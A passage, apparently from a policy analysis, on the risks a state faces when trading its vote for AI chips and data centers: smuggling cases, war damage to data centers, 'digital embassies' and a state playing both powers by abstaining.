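A smuggling case could stop deliveries to a state that had voted as agreed. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and an earlier case involved routes through Thailand and Malaysia. If there were a one in five chance that such a scandal would block the chips however the state voted, a *q* of 0.25 would fall to 0.20, and the expected payment in the worked example would fall from $50 million to $40 million. A payer that wanted to avoid delivering could also cite fears of smuggling, and the state would struggle to prove that they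 were a pretext.

War can destroy the chips and data centers a state receives for its vote. Iran's attacks have already damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. A large cloud company can move its customers' work to another country, but a government that runs its own data center may have nowhere to move its own, as the consultant Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM. Some Gulf officials are interested in "digital embassies", servers in another country that stay under the owner's laws. Estonia has kept copies of its main government databases in Luxembourg this way since 2019. The arrangement protects the data, but the host government gains some influence over the state that stores it there.

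Finally, the state may accept offers from both powers. It could take American licenses and Chinese engineers, then abstain and tell each side that it had refused the other. Both would see the abstention in a recorded vote, but the voting rule would determine whether it had the same effect as a "no". Neither power could complain publicly without admitting what it had offered.
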